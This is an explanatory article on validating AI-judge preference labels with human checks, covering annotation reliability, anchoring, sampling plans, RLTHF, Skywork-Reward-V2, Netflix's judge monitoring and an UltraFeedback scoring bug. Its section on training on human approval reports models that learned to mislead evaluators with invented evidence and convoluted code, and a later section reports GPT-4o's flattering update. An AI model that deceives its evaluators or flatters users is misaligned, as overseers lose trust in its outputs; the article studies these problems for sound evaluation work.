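A 1% failure rate would mean about 1,000 serious failures in a training set of 100,000 preference labels. When people check a sample and find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of items checked. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 items and find no failures, and for 0.01%, about 30,000.

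The formulas in the worked example are unsuitable here. If neither the people nor the judge finds a failure in the sample, every human-minus-judge difference is zero, and so is their calculated variance. The developer would then get a very narrow margin of error only because no failures were found.

Judge labels don't reduce the number of human checks by much either. If 99.9% of items are free of serious failures, the limit found by Dorner and colleagues applies to any judge that agrees with people on at most 99.9% of items. Even millions of labels from such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

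## When the human labels are themselves unreliable

The checks so far all count a judge as wrong when it disagrees with people. But people get tired, misread instructions and click the wrong button, and on some tasks a good model makes fewer mistakes than they do. On those tasks, checking the model's labels against human ones could do more harm than good.

Suppose an AI judge is right on 95% of pairs, human labelers are right on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The judge and the humans agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 77% of pairs (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20). A second judge is right on only 80% of pairs but makes exactly the same mistakes as the humans, so it agrees with them on every pair. A developer who chooses between the judges by agreement rate will choose the less accurate one.

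Part of this objection is true. Calderon and colleagues point out that models avoid human problems such as fatigue and misread guidelines, and they cite research in which models outperformed crowdworkers. But a developer can only learn that a judge is right 95% of the time by comparing its labels with a reference, such as test results or more careful human labels. The developer therefore has to know how human labels go wrong and which questions people shouldn't be answering.

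### Five reviewers who agree and are wrong

Reliability is how consistently people give the same answer, while validity is whether their answers measure what they are supposed to measure. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline.

Suppose five reviewers are told to check only whether an answer's facts are accurate. All five pass an answer that omits a deadline. They agree perfectly, yet a citizen who relies on the answer could miss the deadline. Adding more reviewers with the same incomplete instruction won't help, just as adding judges to a panel won't help if they all share a bias. A judge tuned to match these reviewers would learn to ignore missing deadlines.

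Readers of published research often can't tell whether something like this happened. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long generated texts.

| Information about the human evaluation | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| What the reviewers were assessing | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of reviewers | 77% |
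| Instructions to reviewers | About half |
| Agreement between reviewers | 46% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | About 30% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |
| A calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details in each paper and counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it. More than half of the papers reported seven or fewer, although the researchers would expect most studies to report 15 or 16. Papers that used human labels to check a language-model judge were not obviously better documented than the rest.

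Missing documentation doesn't prove that the labels were bad, since researchers may have trained their reviewers carefully without reporting it. Good documentation is also harder than it looks. Mei and colleagues offer a paragraph about their own study as a template, but it reports 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions, while their methods section reports 81%. A larger audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), found that papers from 2018 to 2025 often omitted training, agreement values and how disputes were settled, especially when people were evaluating models.

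### Anchoring on a suggestion

A common way to save time is to show people the model's answer and ask them to correct it. This can lead to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers.

In the main part of the study, crowdworkers read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each quote, choosing from 20 themes such as mistrust of vaccines. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, one as plain text, one as text that named AI as the source, and one already highlighted on the form.

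| | Unaided | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of the five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per annotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds themes that people didn't choose or misses ones they did. The 0.79 comes from the group with plain-text suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so its score rose only because the human labels changed.

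The suggestions also made people more confident but no faster, though the groups that saw them answered an extra question, which may account for the added time. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result, because all the groups did about equally well on questions testing basic understanding.

The effect was large enough to change a conclusion about the conversations. Unaided crowdworkers found four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making data the rarest personal motivation. With plain-text suggestions, crowdworkers found 19, and data tied for second most common.

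Some of those extra labels may have been right. With 20 themes to remember, people could overlook one until a suggestion reminded them, and the experiment had no independent answer key. But the labels are useless for checking a judge either way, because they no longer provide a separate opinion. Higher agreement among the five people would also have misled anyone who took it as a sign of quality. The task was deliberately ambiguous and the model is old, so the effect may be smaller for experts choosing between two responses.

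People who like AI may be worse at catching its mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed labels that an AI system had already assigned to tables of emissions data. Those with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate, mainly because they corrected more of the wrong labels. The accuracy of the first three sets of labels had no effect on how people handled the next seven, so seeing the AI make early mistakes apparently didn't make them more careful.

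### Annotators who use chatbots

Crowdworkers may also give the whole task to a chatbot, since they are usually paid by the task. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of workers used a language model for a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site.

More recent evidence is mixed. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The usual clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work, neither of which is proof. Six of the 44 had kept the affected answers without marking them. Nine of the 155 respondents also admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

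On the other side, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human, compared with about 16% from a thirteenth source, Mechanical Turk. Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, funded the study and built the detector, which outside researchers can't examine. The study also looked mainly for chatbots completing surveys on their own, rather than people asking chatbots for help. In a survey of around 800 Prolific participants reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a quarter said they sometimes used AI to help with written answers, and under 10% said they used it very frequently.

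All of these figures concern written answers. Choosing between two responses takes one click, so workers have less typing to avoid. But when the responses are long, pasting them into a chatbot could save a lot of reading, and it would leave no suspicious prose. Suppose real human labels would match the judge on 70% of pairs, but 30% of the labels come from a chatbot that matches it on 95%. The measured agreement would be 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 95%, or 77.5%. The developer would think the judge was better than it is, and collecting more labels from the same workers wouldn't correct the figure.

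### Confident and well-presented answers

People can make systematic errors even without using a chatbot. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer either assertively or cautiously, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and carefully checked a subset themselves for comparison. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings, although some of that may be because better answers deserve more confidence.

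Citations can have a similar effect. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from models that could search the web, and they favoured answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations helped almost as much as ones that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in a model of the votes), presumably because most users didn't open the links. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

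Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, however, clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Length also affected their votes less than half as much as it did in *Search Arena*. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found that people penalised mismatches between the citations in an answer and its list of references. They preferred a wider range of sources but fewer citations in total. Length still made an estimated 21-point difference in win rate.

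It is often unclear whether preferring good presentation is an error. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 French votes on answers from 116 models. Of the features it measured, bold text and varied vocabulary were most consistently linked to winning. Bold text can make an answer easier to use, and people are entitled to prefer it.

Human labels can mislead a developer who mistakes a preference for presentation for a judgment of substance. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally often with a human's and an AI system's comments on individual sentences. When they chose between the two sets as a whole, 43.9% preferred the AI's comments and 23.4% the human's. The paper attributes this preference to style and structure. A developer who had recorded only the overall preference might have concluded that the AI system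 was better at recognising ableist language.

### Training on human approval

If people approve of convincing mistakes, training on their approval might teach a model to make its mistakes more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. The researchers trained models on rewards meant to imitate human judgement, then asked people to assess answers from before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

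| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, preference model trained on evaluations of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, preference model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' performance on the tasks, but people approved of their answers more often. The trained models invented more believable evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own quick tests.

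The experiment behind this well-known result had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the preference models never saw the passage that the questions were about. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, which was too little to answer the question in roughly 86% to 88% of cases. It therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly and could learn little except how to sound convincing.

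Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, full passages and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. They did not rerun the other two set-ups or repeat the human evaluation. They don't dispute the general risk, and say that optimising for user approval has caused the problem in real products.

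The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training has this effect. It does less to weaken the finding that people accepted most of the wrong reading answers after training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so the evaluators were short of information too. In both cases, whoever assigned the reward or label couldn't properly check the answer and had to go by how plausible it sounded.

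### Disagreement that is not a mistake

Two careful people can label a pair differently because they want different things. Suppose that, across a set of similar pairs, 60% of people prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one. If one randomly chosen person labels each pair, about 60% of the labels will favour the blunt answer. If five people label each pair and the developer keeps only the majority vote, that share rises to 68%, and with 25 people it is about 85%. Extra annotators normally help by cancelling out mistakes, but here they make the minority's preference rarer in the labels than it is among people. A preference model trained on the majority labels will therefore overestimate how many people prefer blunt answers.

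Majority voting is still the most common way to resolve disagreements. Among the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample that explained their method, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the answers and 17% had people reach a consensus.

The developer could keep all the individual labels and train on the proportions, giving a soft label of 0.6 in this example. That preserves the size of the minority but not who is in it. If most of the people who want a gentle answer are asking about a bereavement, those prompts need different treatment, but an average of 0.6 doesn't show this.

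Disagreements also have different causes, which call for different remedies. Tallam suggests correcting the label if a reviewer missed a date. If the instructions didn't cover deadlines, the developer should rewrite them and recheck the earlier answers. If the question lacked essential information, the best answer may be to ask the user for it. And if reviewers split over whether a customer-service bot should offer a refund at once or try to fix the problem first, the company has to settle that as a matter of business policy rather than leave it to a vote among contractors.

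### Criteria that change during labelling

People may not know exactly what they want until they have read some outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They built a tool that helps people write criteria and check automatic evaluators against their own grades. Users needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out the criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs they had seen.

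Suppose a reviewer grades 100 chatbot answers, 20 of which omit a deadline, with the omissions spread evenly. After 40 answers she realises how much the omissions matter and starts failing them, but she doesn't regrade the first 40, which include about eight answers that she passed and would now fail. A judge that follows her final standard perfectly will therefore agree with only about 92 of her 100 labels.

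People should be free to change their minds about the criteria as they label, because the later standard is often better. A sensible way to prevent drift is to have them label a first batch to settle the criteria, then a fresh batch for the actual check. They can relabel the first batch if the developer wants to use it for training.

Criteria written in advance can also miss much of what people notice when they read. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used outputs that were deliberately made to differ in quality. Annotators who compared the outputs directly recovered the intended order better, and in less time, than those who applied rubrics written by experts. But the better outputs tended to be longer, and about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length, so some of what looked like good judgement may have been a preference for longer text.

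### Getting better labels from people

The easiest improvement is to hide information that annotators don't need. In the audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators compared two responses without seeing the models' names or the automatic scores. They had a reference answer and put correctness first, considering length and formatting only when the responses were otherwise equal. They could also call a tie or say that they couldn't judge the pair. The audit didn't test how much each rule helped. The best evidence for hiding the model's own answer comes from the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, where GPT-4's F1 score rose by 0.32 when annotators saw that answer.

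Experts should catch more mistakes, at least in their own subject. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the researchers found more factual errors than the crowdworkers did, though they also took particular care. But experts still need enough time and information. Wen and colleagues recruited experienced readers and programmers, paid them more for correct decisions and let the programmers run the code, but these evaluators still accepted many wrong answers.

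Adjudication settles a disagreement between two annotators through discussion or a third person's decision. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell when a response uses personal information appropriately, needed responses with specific faults. Two annotators independently checked whether each of these responses contained its intended fault, then resolved their differences. They found that 12% did not, and the researchers corrected the benchmark before using it. *PersEvalBench* did not compare adjudication with a single annotator or a majority vote, so the benefit of adjudication itself is unknown.

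It makes sense to have each labeler write a short reason before the discussion starts. The reasons would help the adjudicator distinguish a careless mistake from a gap in the instructions, and make it harder for the more confident labeler to prevail through confidence alone. Writing them takes time, so a developer might ask for them only when the labels differ.

The largest gains probably come from giving people, or the training process, access to the right answer. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. For code or arithmetic, the developer can often use the tests described earlier instead of people for this step.

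AI critiques could help people judge answers that no test can check. A model points out possible mistakes, and a person decides whether they are real. Wen and colleagues list critiques as one kind of AI assistance, along with writing test cases, breaking a task into parts and staging a debate between models. They note that most of this work had not been tested on subtle, misleading errors, which people most need help with.

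A critique can also anchor people, so they should record a choice before reading it and another afterwards. Suppose people are right on 140 of 200 pairs with known answers before reading the critiques and on 160 afterwards, having corrected 30 mistakes and made 10 new ones. The critiques helped overall, but the developer should read the critiques for the 10 new mistakes to see how they misled people. On pairs without a known answer, the first choices are safer for measuring agreement with the judge, particularly if the critic is the same model as the judge or a closely related one.

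### What to ask people

Much of the unreliability comes from asking people to judge several qualities with one click. Someone may prefer answer A because it is more accurate, easier to read, kinder or just longer. Developers can get more information from the same people by asking about each quality separately, as in this example based on Tallam's chatbot.

| Question | Who or what should settle it |
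|---|---|
| Is the deadline in the answer correct? | The official notice |
| Does the link to the application form work? | A program that opens it |
| Must an answer about eligibility mention the deadline? | The department responsible, after hearing from applicants |
| Can an ordinary applicant follow the instructions? | Applicants who try to follow them |
| Is the tone acceptable? | The people the service is for |

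A reviewer's opinion about the deadline has no special authority, even if many others share it. If the judge has looked up the notice and the reviewer hasn't, the developer should side with the judge. Where no source or test can settle a fact, as with many medical answers, experts with enough time are the best available standard, but their estimates could still be wrong.

What an answer should include and what tone is acceptable depend on what people want, so a model cannot overrule them by knowing more. A judge might predict their preferences very well, but its prediction is right only if it matches what they would say. A hurried click is still weak evidence of what people want, because they can misread an answer or change their minds when they learn that its confident claims are false. The developer should therefore ask those affected after they have had a fair chance to understand what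 they are choosing.

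## Deciding which items people should label

When a judge does most of the labelling, developers can use human labels to measure how often it is wrong and to correct its mistakes. They need a random sample to measure the error rate, but they can correct mistakes faster if people read the pairs the judge is most likely to have mislabelled, so they have to divide a limited budget between the two.

### Random and targeted samples

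Suppose a judge has labelled 10,000 pairs. It was unsure about 2,000 of them, giving the two responses nearly equal probabilities, and people would agree with 60% of those labels. It was confident about the other 8,000, and people would agree with 90% of those, so overall agreement is 84%. The developer can afford 500 human labels, which we assume for simplicity are always right.

| Pairs that people label | Judge's mistakes found | Agreement in the sample | 95% margin for overall agreement, after weighting |
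|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 80 | 84% | 3.2 points |
| 400 unsure, 100 confident | 170 | 66% | 4.8 points |
| 500 unsure | 200 | 60% | No estimate possible |

The second plan finds more than twice as many mistakes as the first, but its 66% agreement rate understates overall agreement because unsure pairs make up 80% of the sample and only 20% of the data. To correct this, the developer has to weight each group by its share of the data, which gives 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%. The 500 labels still measure overall agreement only about as precisely as 224 random ones. Weighting can't correct the third plan's rate, because confident pairs had no chance of being selected.

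The third plan also misses half of the judge's mistakes, since 800 are among the unsure pairs (40% of 2,000) and 800 are among the confident ones (10% of 8,000). The confident mistakes may well be more harmful, because a judge that consistently overrates length will often be sure of its answer, and a policy can learn to exploit that pattern. Some of the correction budget should therefore go to confident pairs.

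A sensible approach is to set aside the random sample first. With 250 random labels, the developer can measure overall agreement to within about 4.5 points and find 40 mistakes. Using the other 250 labels on low-confidence pairs would find about 100 more.

The developer should also keep the two sets of labels apart. If it rewrites the judge's instructions to fix mistakes in the random sample, agreement on that sample will rise even if the judge is no better elsewhere, so the next measurement needs new random pairs.

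One sample can serve both purposes if every item has a known chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a Meta tool that combines this kind of sampling with model scores. This approach suits rare problems, such as posts that break a platform's rules, because a purely random sample might contain hardly any.

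### Sending suspicious labels to people

The judge's own confidence is only one guide to where its mistakes are. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a preference model to find labels that don't fit the general pattern:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The developer trains a preference model on these labels.
3. The preference model scores both responses in each pair. The developer subtracts the loser's score from the winner's and ranks the pairs by this gap.
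4. A large positive gap means that the label fits what the preference model has learned, so it is probably right. A strongly negative gap means that the preference model contradicts the label, and the developer reverses the label without asking anyone.
5. People label the next group of suspicious pairs, just above the ones the developer reversed.
6. The developer trains a new preference model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and the AI labels that look most reliable. It then returns to step 3.

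Xu and colleagues ran this on a random quarter of each dataset. In each round, people labelled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. After six rounds on a dialogue dataset, the preference model's accuracy on test pairs was 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's labels. On summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after seven rounds. The final preference model then labelled the full dataset.

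Xu and colleagues also trained policies on different sets of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's responses to those of the starting model.

| Labels used in training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% or 7% replaced by reference labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with the same number of reference labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
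| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Reference labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did better than using the same number of reference labels at random, and better than using them for every pair. The reference labels stood in for human answers and nobody labelled anything for the experiment, so it did not directly test how much a small amount of human work helps. Xu and colleagues made the reference labels by training a preference model on the datasets' original human labels, then reversing every label that the model contradicted, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels.

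This probably makes the method look better than it is. The reference labels follow patterns that a preference model can learn, which helps the method because it uses a preference model to find mistakes. Real people would also make more errors on the pairs it sends them. Xu and colleagues say that human mistakes in the original datasets are mixed in with these hard pairs, although they expect people to make fewer mistakes when they have less to label. The original human labels were barely better than GPT-4o's, so it is unclear how much real annotators would have improved the results.

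A further test showed that how the labels are handled matters as much as which items are selected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, accuracy on dialogue started at 75.0%. After five rounds without new reference labels, it was 75.7%. Adding reference labels, but neither repeating them nor removing doubtful AI labels, gave 75.8%. The full method, which did all three, reached 87.7%. The few corrections apparently had little effect when the uncorrected mistakes outnumbered them.

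Another approach is to learn which pairs are worth a human label. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, started from pairs that had both a human label and an AI label. They trained preference models on many mixtures of the two, then trained another model to predict how well a preference model trained on any mixture would perform. For new data, a program chooses the mixture with the highest predicted performance. In their tests, the chosen mixtures did better than human or AI labels alone. The approach takes a lot of preparation, and its choices can only be as good as the benchmark that measures performance.

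### Extending a small verified set

RLTHF corrects one dataset at a time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to get more use out of a modest number of human labels. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, most of them written by language models, and had to find out which labels to trust.

Annotators first checked a small starting set of pairs. Language models described each pair, including the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain. The annotators could correct these descriptions and use search engines or AI models, but they made the final decision themselves.

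Liu and colleagues then repeated a cycle eight times. They trained a preference model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on human-verified ones. For each mistake, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified data. They also retrieved a few pairs similar to those the model had judged correctly but with low confidence. A group of language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples, so one human label could influence the labels of many pairs that nobody had read.

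The last stage used no new human labels. It used a preference model trained only on human-verified pairs to help decide which of the remaining public labels to keep. The final dataset had 26 million pairs, and Liu and colleagues say that people fully verified fewer than 500,000, or under 2%. The real number may be much lower, because they also report 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

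The resulting 8-billion-parameter preference model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8%. Much of the improvement is due to the new model's training data, since adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting set had brought almost no improvement in an earlier test.

In a test limited to the first cycle, filtering new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Another test shows that people also needed help:

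| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 points |
| Descriptions of the pair as well | 1.1 points |
| The full procedure, with search and AI tools | 3.2 points |

Most of the benefit of human checking therefore came from the information and tools people had. A developer that sends its hardest pairs to crowdworkers and shows them only the two responses may gain very little.

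Liu and colleagues also tested how often different methods matched their verified labels. On objective questions, language models alone matched 75% of them, people without AI tools 81%, and the full combination of people, models and retrieved examples 93%. On subjective questions, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. This comparison favours the combination, because the people who made the verified labels had also used AI tools.

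The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. That is a reasonable way to build a clean dataset, but the results provide little evidence about contested questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not capture minority preferences.

### Why adding AI labels to human ones made no difference

Lee and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they trained a preference model for summaries on both human and AI labels. People preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone. The difference was not significant, and raters showed no clear preference when they compared the two policies directly.

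This doesn't contradict the results from RLTHF and Skywork, because Lee and colleagues added AI labels to a full set of human ones, while the other two groups had mostly AI labels and used a few human ones to correct them. A judge may add nothing useful when a developer can afford human labels for all its data, but the same judge's labels may still be worth correcting when the developer can't.

Lee and colleagues also didn't select which pairs went to which kind of labeller. Their experiment is closest to the version of RLTHF that added new labels to a large set of old ones, and that version also gained almost nothing.

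They suggest two alternatives that they didn't test. One is to collect far more AI labels than human ones, since AI labels are cheaper. The other is to train on AI feedback first, then ask people to compare responses from the improved policy. The second seems promising because people would label the kinds of response that the policy writes after that training.

Lee and colleagues compared trained policies by having people choose between their summaries. The main results for RLTHF and Skywork, however, come from existing labels, benchmarks and an AI judge, so the case for selecting which pairs people label is promising but not settled. A developer can test selection fairly cheaply by sending the same number of random pairs to people, training a second policy on those labels and having people compare the two policies.

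### Watching a judge in use at Netflix

A judge that was good enough at the start still has to be checked as its work changes. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix does this. A language model writes short messages explaining why someone might like a title, usually by comparing it with something they have watched. A judge decides whether each message is good enough to show. The judge doesn't produce preference labels for training, but the same routine could work for one that does.

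Netflix's writing experts set the criteria and wrote guidelines for the human raters. The guidelines also served as the first version of the judge's rubric. Raters marked each message as a pass or a fail and gave a written reason for every fail. This produced about 900 labelled messages, of which about 54% were fails. Failures are much rarer in normal use, so this is a targeted set. Kong and colleagues say the judge's results on it don't measure how often bad messages occur in normal use.

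They tuned a separate rubric for each of three essential criteria:

1. The judge labels the messages and gives its reasons.
2. Where the judge and the rater both fail a message, another model checks whether their reasons match.
3. A third model reads the wrong labels and the mismatched reasons, then rewrites the rubric.
4. The cycle repeats, and the developers keep the version with the best score on separate messages.

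The score gives three times as much weight to catching bad messages as to passing good ones, because a rejected message can be rewritten, while a bad one that passes reaches viewers. The reasons matter because the message-writing model uses them as instructions for its next attempt. People checked 300 pairs of reasons and agreed with the model 98.6% of the time on whether the reasons in a pair matched, though this is easier than judging the messages themselves.

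On two of the three criteria, comparing reasons helped the judge catch more bad messages than tuning on labels alone did. On one of those two, the judge also rejected more good messages. On the third, the original rubric was already close to its limit and the two methods did about equally well.

In use, the judge assessed hundreds of thousands of messages a week. The writing model could revise a rejected message up to three times before the system dropped it, and over 75% eventually passed. People rated about 300 messages a week, or roughly one in a thousand. The sample had fixed proportions of messages that passed at once, passed after revision and never passed. It also included extra messages about new titles, where the judge was most likely to perform poorly.

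This makes one week comparable with the next, but the raw results don't represent the whole stream of messages. Netflix would have to weight them first, as in the example above.

At least three people rated each message, and Netflix took the majority answer as correct. It compared both the judge and each rater with that answer. The system raises an alert if:

judge's score < raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores.

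Suppose three raters catch 90%, 84% and 78% of the bad messages. Their average is 84% and the standard deviation is 6 points, so the judge has to catch at least 72%, which is two standard deviations below the average. In a harder week, the raters might catch 95%, 80% and 65%. The average is then 80%, the standard deviation is 15 points and the threshold falls to 50%.

Kong and colleagues want the threshold to fall in such weeks, so that the judge isn't penalised for cases that people also find hard. But a judge that misses half the bad messages would then raise no alert. Three raters are also too few for a reliable standard deviation. It would be safer to add a fixed minimum, and to treat a sudden rise in disagreement between raters as a separate alert, since it may mean the guidelines are unclear.

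An alert starts another round of tuning, and a person has to approve the new rubric before it is used. Netflix keeps the old rubric in case the new one is worse. During a five-week trial with tens of millions of members, the judge never triggered an alert. That is a good sign for the judge, but it means nobody has seen the automatic repair work in live use.

The most useful findings came from people reading the messages. Whether some messages were acceptable depended on how confidently the model had phrased them. Others compared stand-up specials that shared labels but came from very different cultural contexts. Still others met every essential criterion but were confusing. These problems didn't necessarily lower the agreement scores. When a problem kept recurring, the experts changed the guidelines and retuned the judge.

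Kong and colleagues leave out the exact criteria, the names of the models and the details of how Netflix trains its raters. They report how much tuning improved the judge but not how often it agreed with people, so outsiders can't tell how good it was. In the trial, members who saw the messages watched 0.2% more new content than members who saw none, and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. This comparison doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

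Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* similarly treats a judge's score as a stand-in for the outcome a company cares about, and recommends checking it against what happens to users. To isolate the judge's effect, a company could show judge-filtered messages to one group of users and unfiltered messages to another, if the unfiltered ones are safe enough to show.

### Problems that people noticed

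UltraFeedback is a widely used public dataset in which GPT-4 rated and critiqued about 256,000 responses. In 2023, staff at Argilla, which makes data-labelling tools, sorted the responses by score and read some of the highest-scoring ones. Many were terrible, and GPT-4's critiques of them were harshly negative, but their recorded score was 10.

Argilla traced the problem to the code that processed the ratings, which had turned some scores of 1 into 10. It estimated that about 2,000 scores, less than 1% of the total, were wrong. GPT-4 had judged the affected responses correctly, so a better judge or clearer principles would not have prevented the errors. Training on the scores would have rewarded some of the worst responses in the dataset.

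A random sample of 300 responses would have contained only two or three of these errors, and a reviewer could easily have dismissed them as bad judgement by GPT-4. Comparing the highest scores with their critiques revealed the pattern quickly. This check takes an afternoon and is worth doing on any set of AI labels before training.

The second case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because the case involved user feedback and not only AI feedback, it isn't evidence that AI judges caused the problem.

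It is still a useful warning about how companies weigh human checks. The automatic evaluations looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery that could confirm their concern. It released the update because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

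That decision set users, who liked individual answers, against testers, who noticed a change in the model's general manner. Asking more users for ratings would probably have strengthened the case for release. It would have been better to collect the conversations that bothered the testers and have other people read them before the launch. OpenAI later said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and consider delaying a release over problems with a model's behaviour.

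### When to change something

Before running a check, a developer should decide which results would lead it to act, because a bad result is easy to explain away when a release is close. The triggers below are suggestions rather than tested standards, and their thresholds should depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

| What is checked | By whom | On which sample | What triggers a change |
|---|---|---|---|
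| The judge's overall agreement with people | At least three trained annotators per pair | New random pairs from current data | Agreement falls below a fixed minimum, or clearly below the last result |
| Agreement in important groups | People who know the language, place or profession | A set number of random pairs from each group | One group falls below the minimum, even if the overall rate is fine |
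| Likely labelling mistakes | Annotators with sources and tools | Unsure or suspicious pairs, plus some confident ones | The same mistake keeps recurring |
| The written principles | The people responsible for them | Pairs where annotators disagree, or where the preferred response reads badly | The principles don't settle the question, or give an answer nobody wants |
| The recorded data | An engineer | The highest and lowest scores, read with the judge's reasons | A score contradicts its reason |
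| A new rubric or judge | Someone with the authority to reject it | The old and new versions' labels on fresh random pairs | The new version is no better overall, or is worse in an important group |
| The trained policy | Experienced testers | Long, open-ended conversations | Several testers report the same concern, even if the measurements look good |
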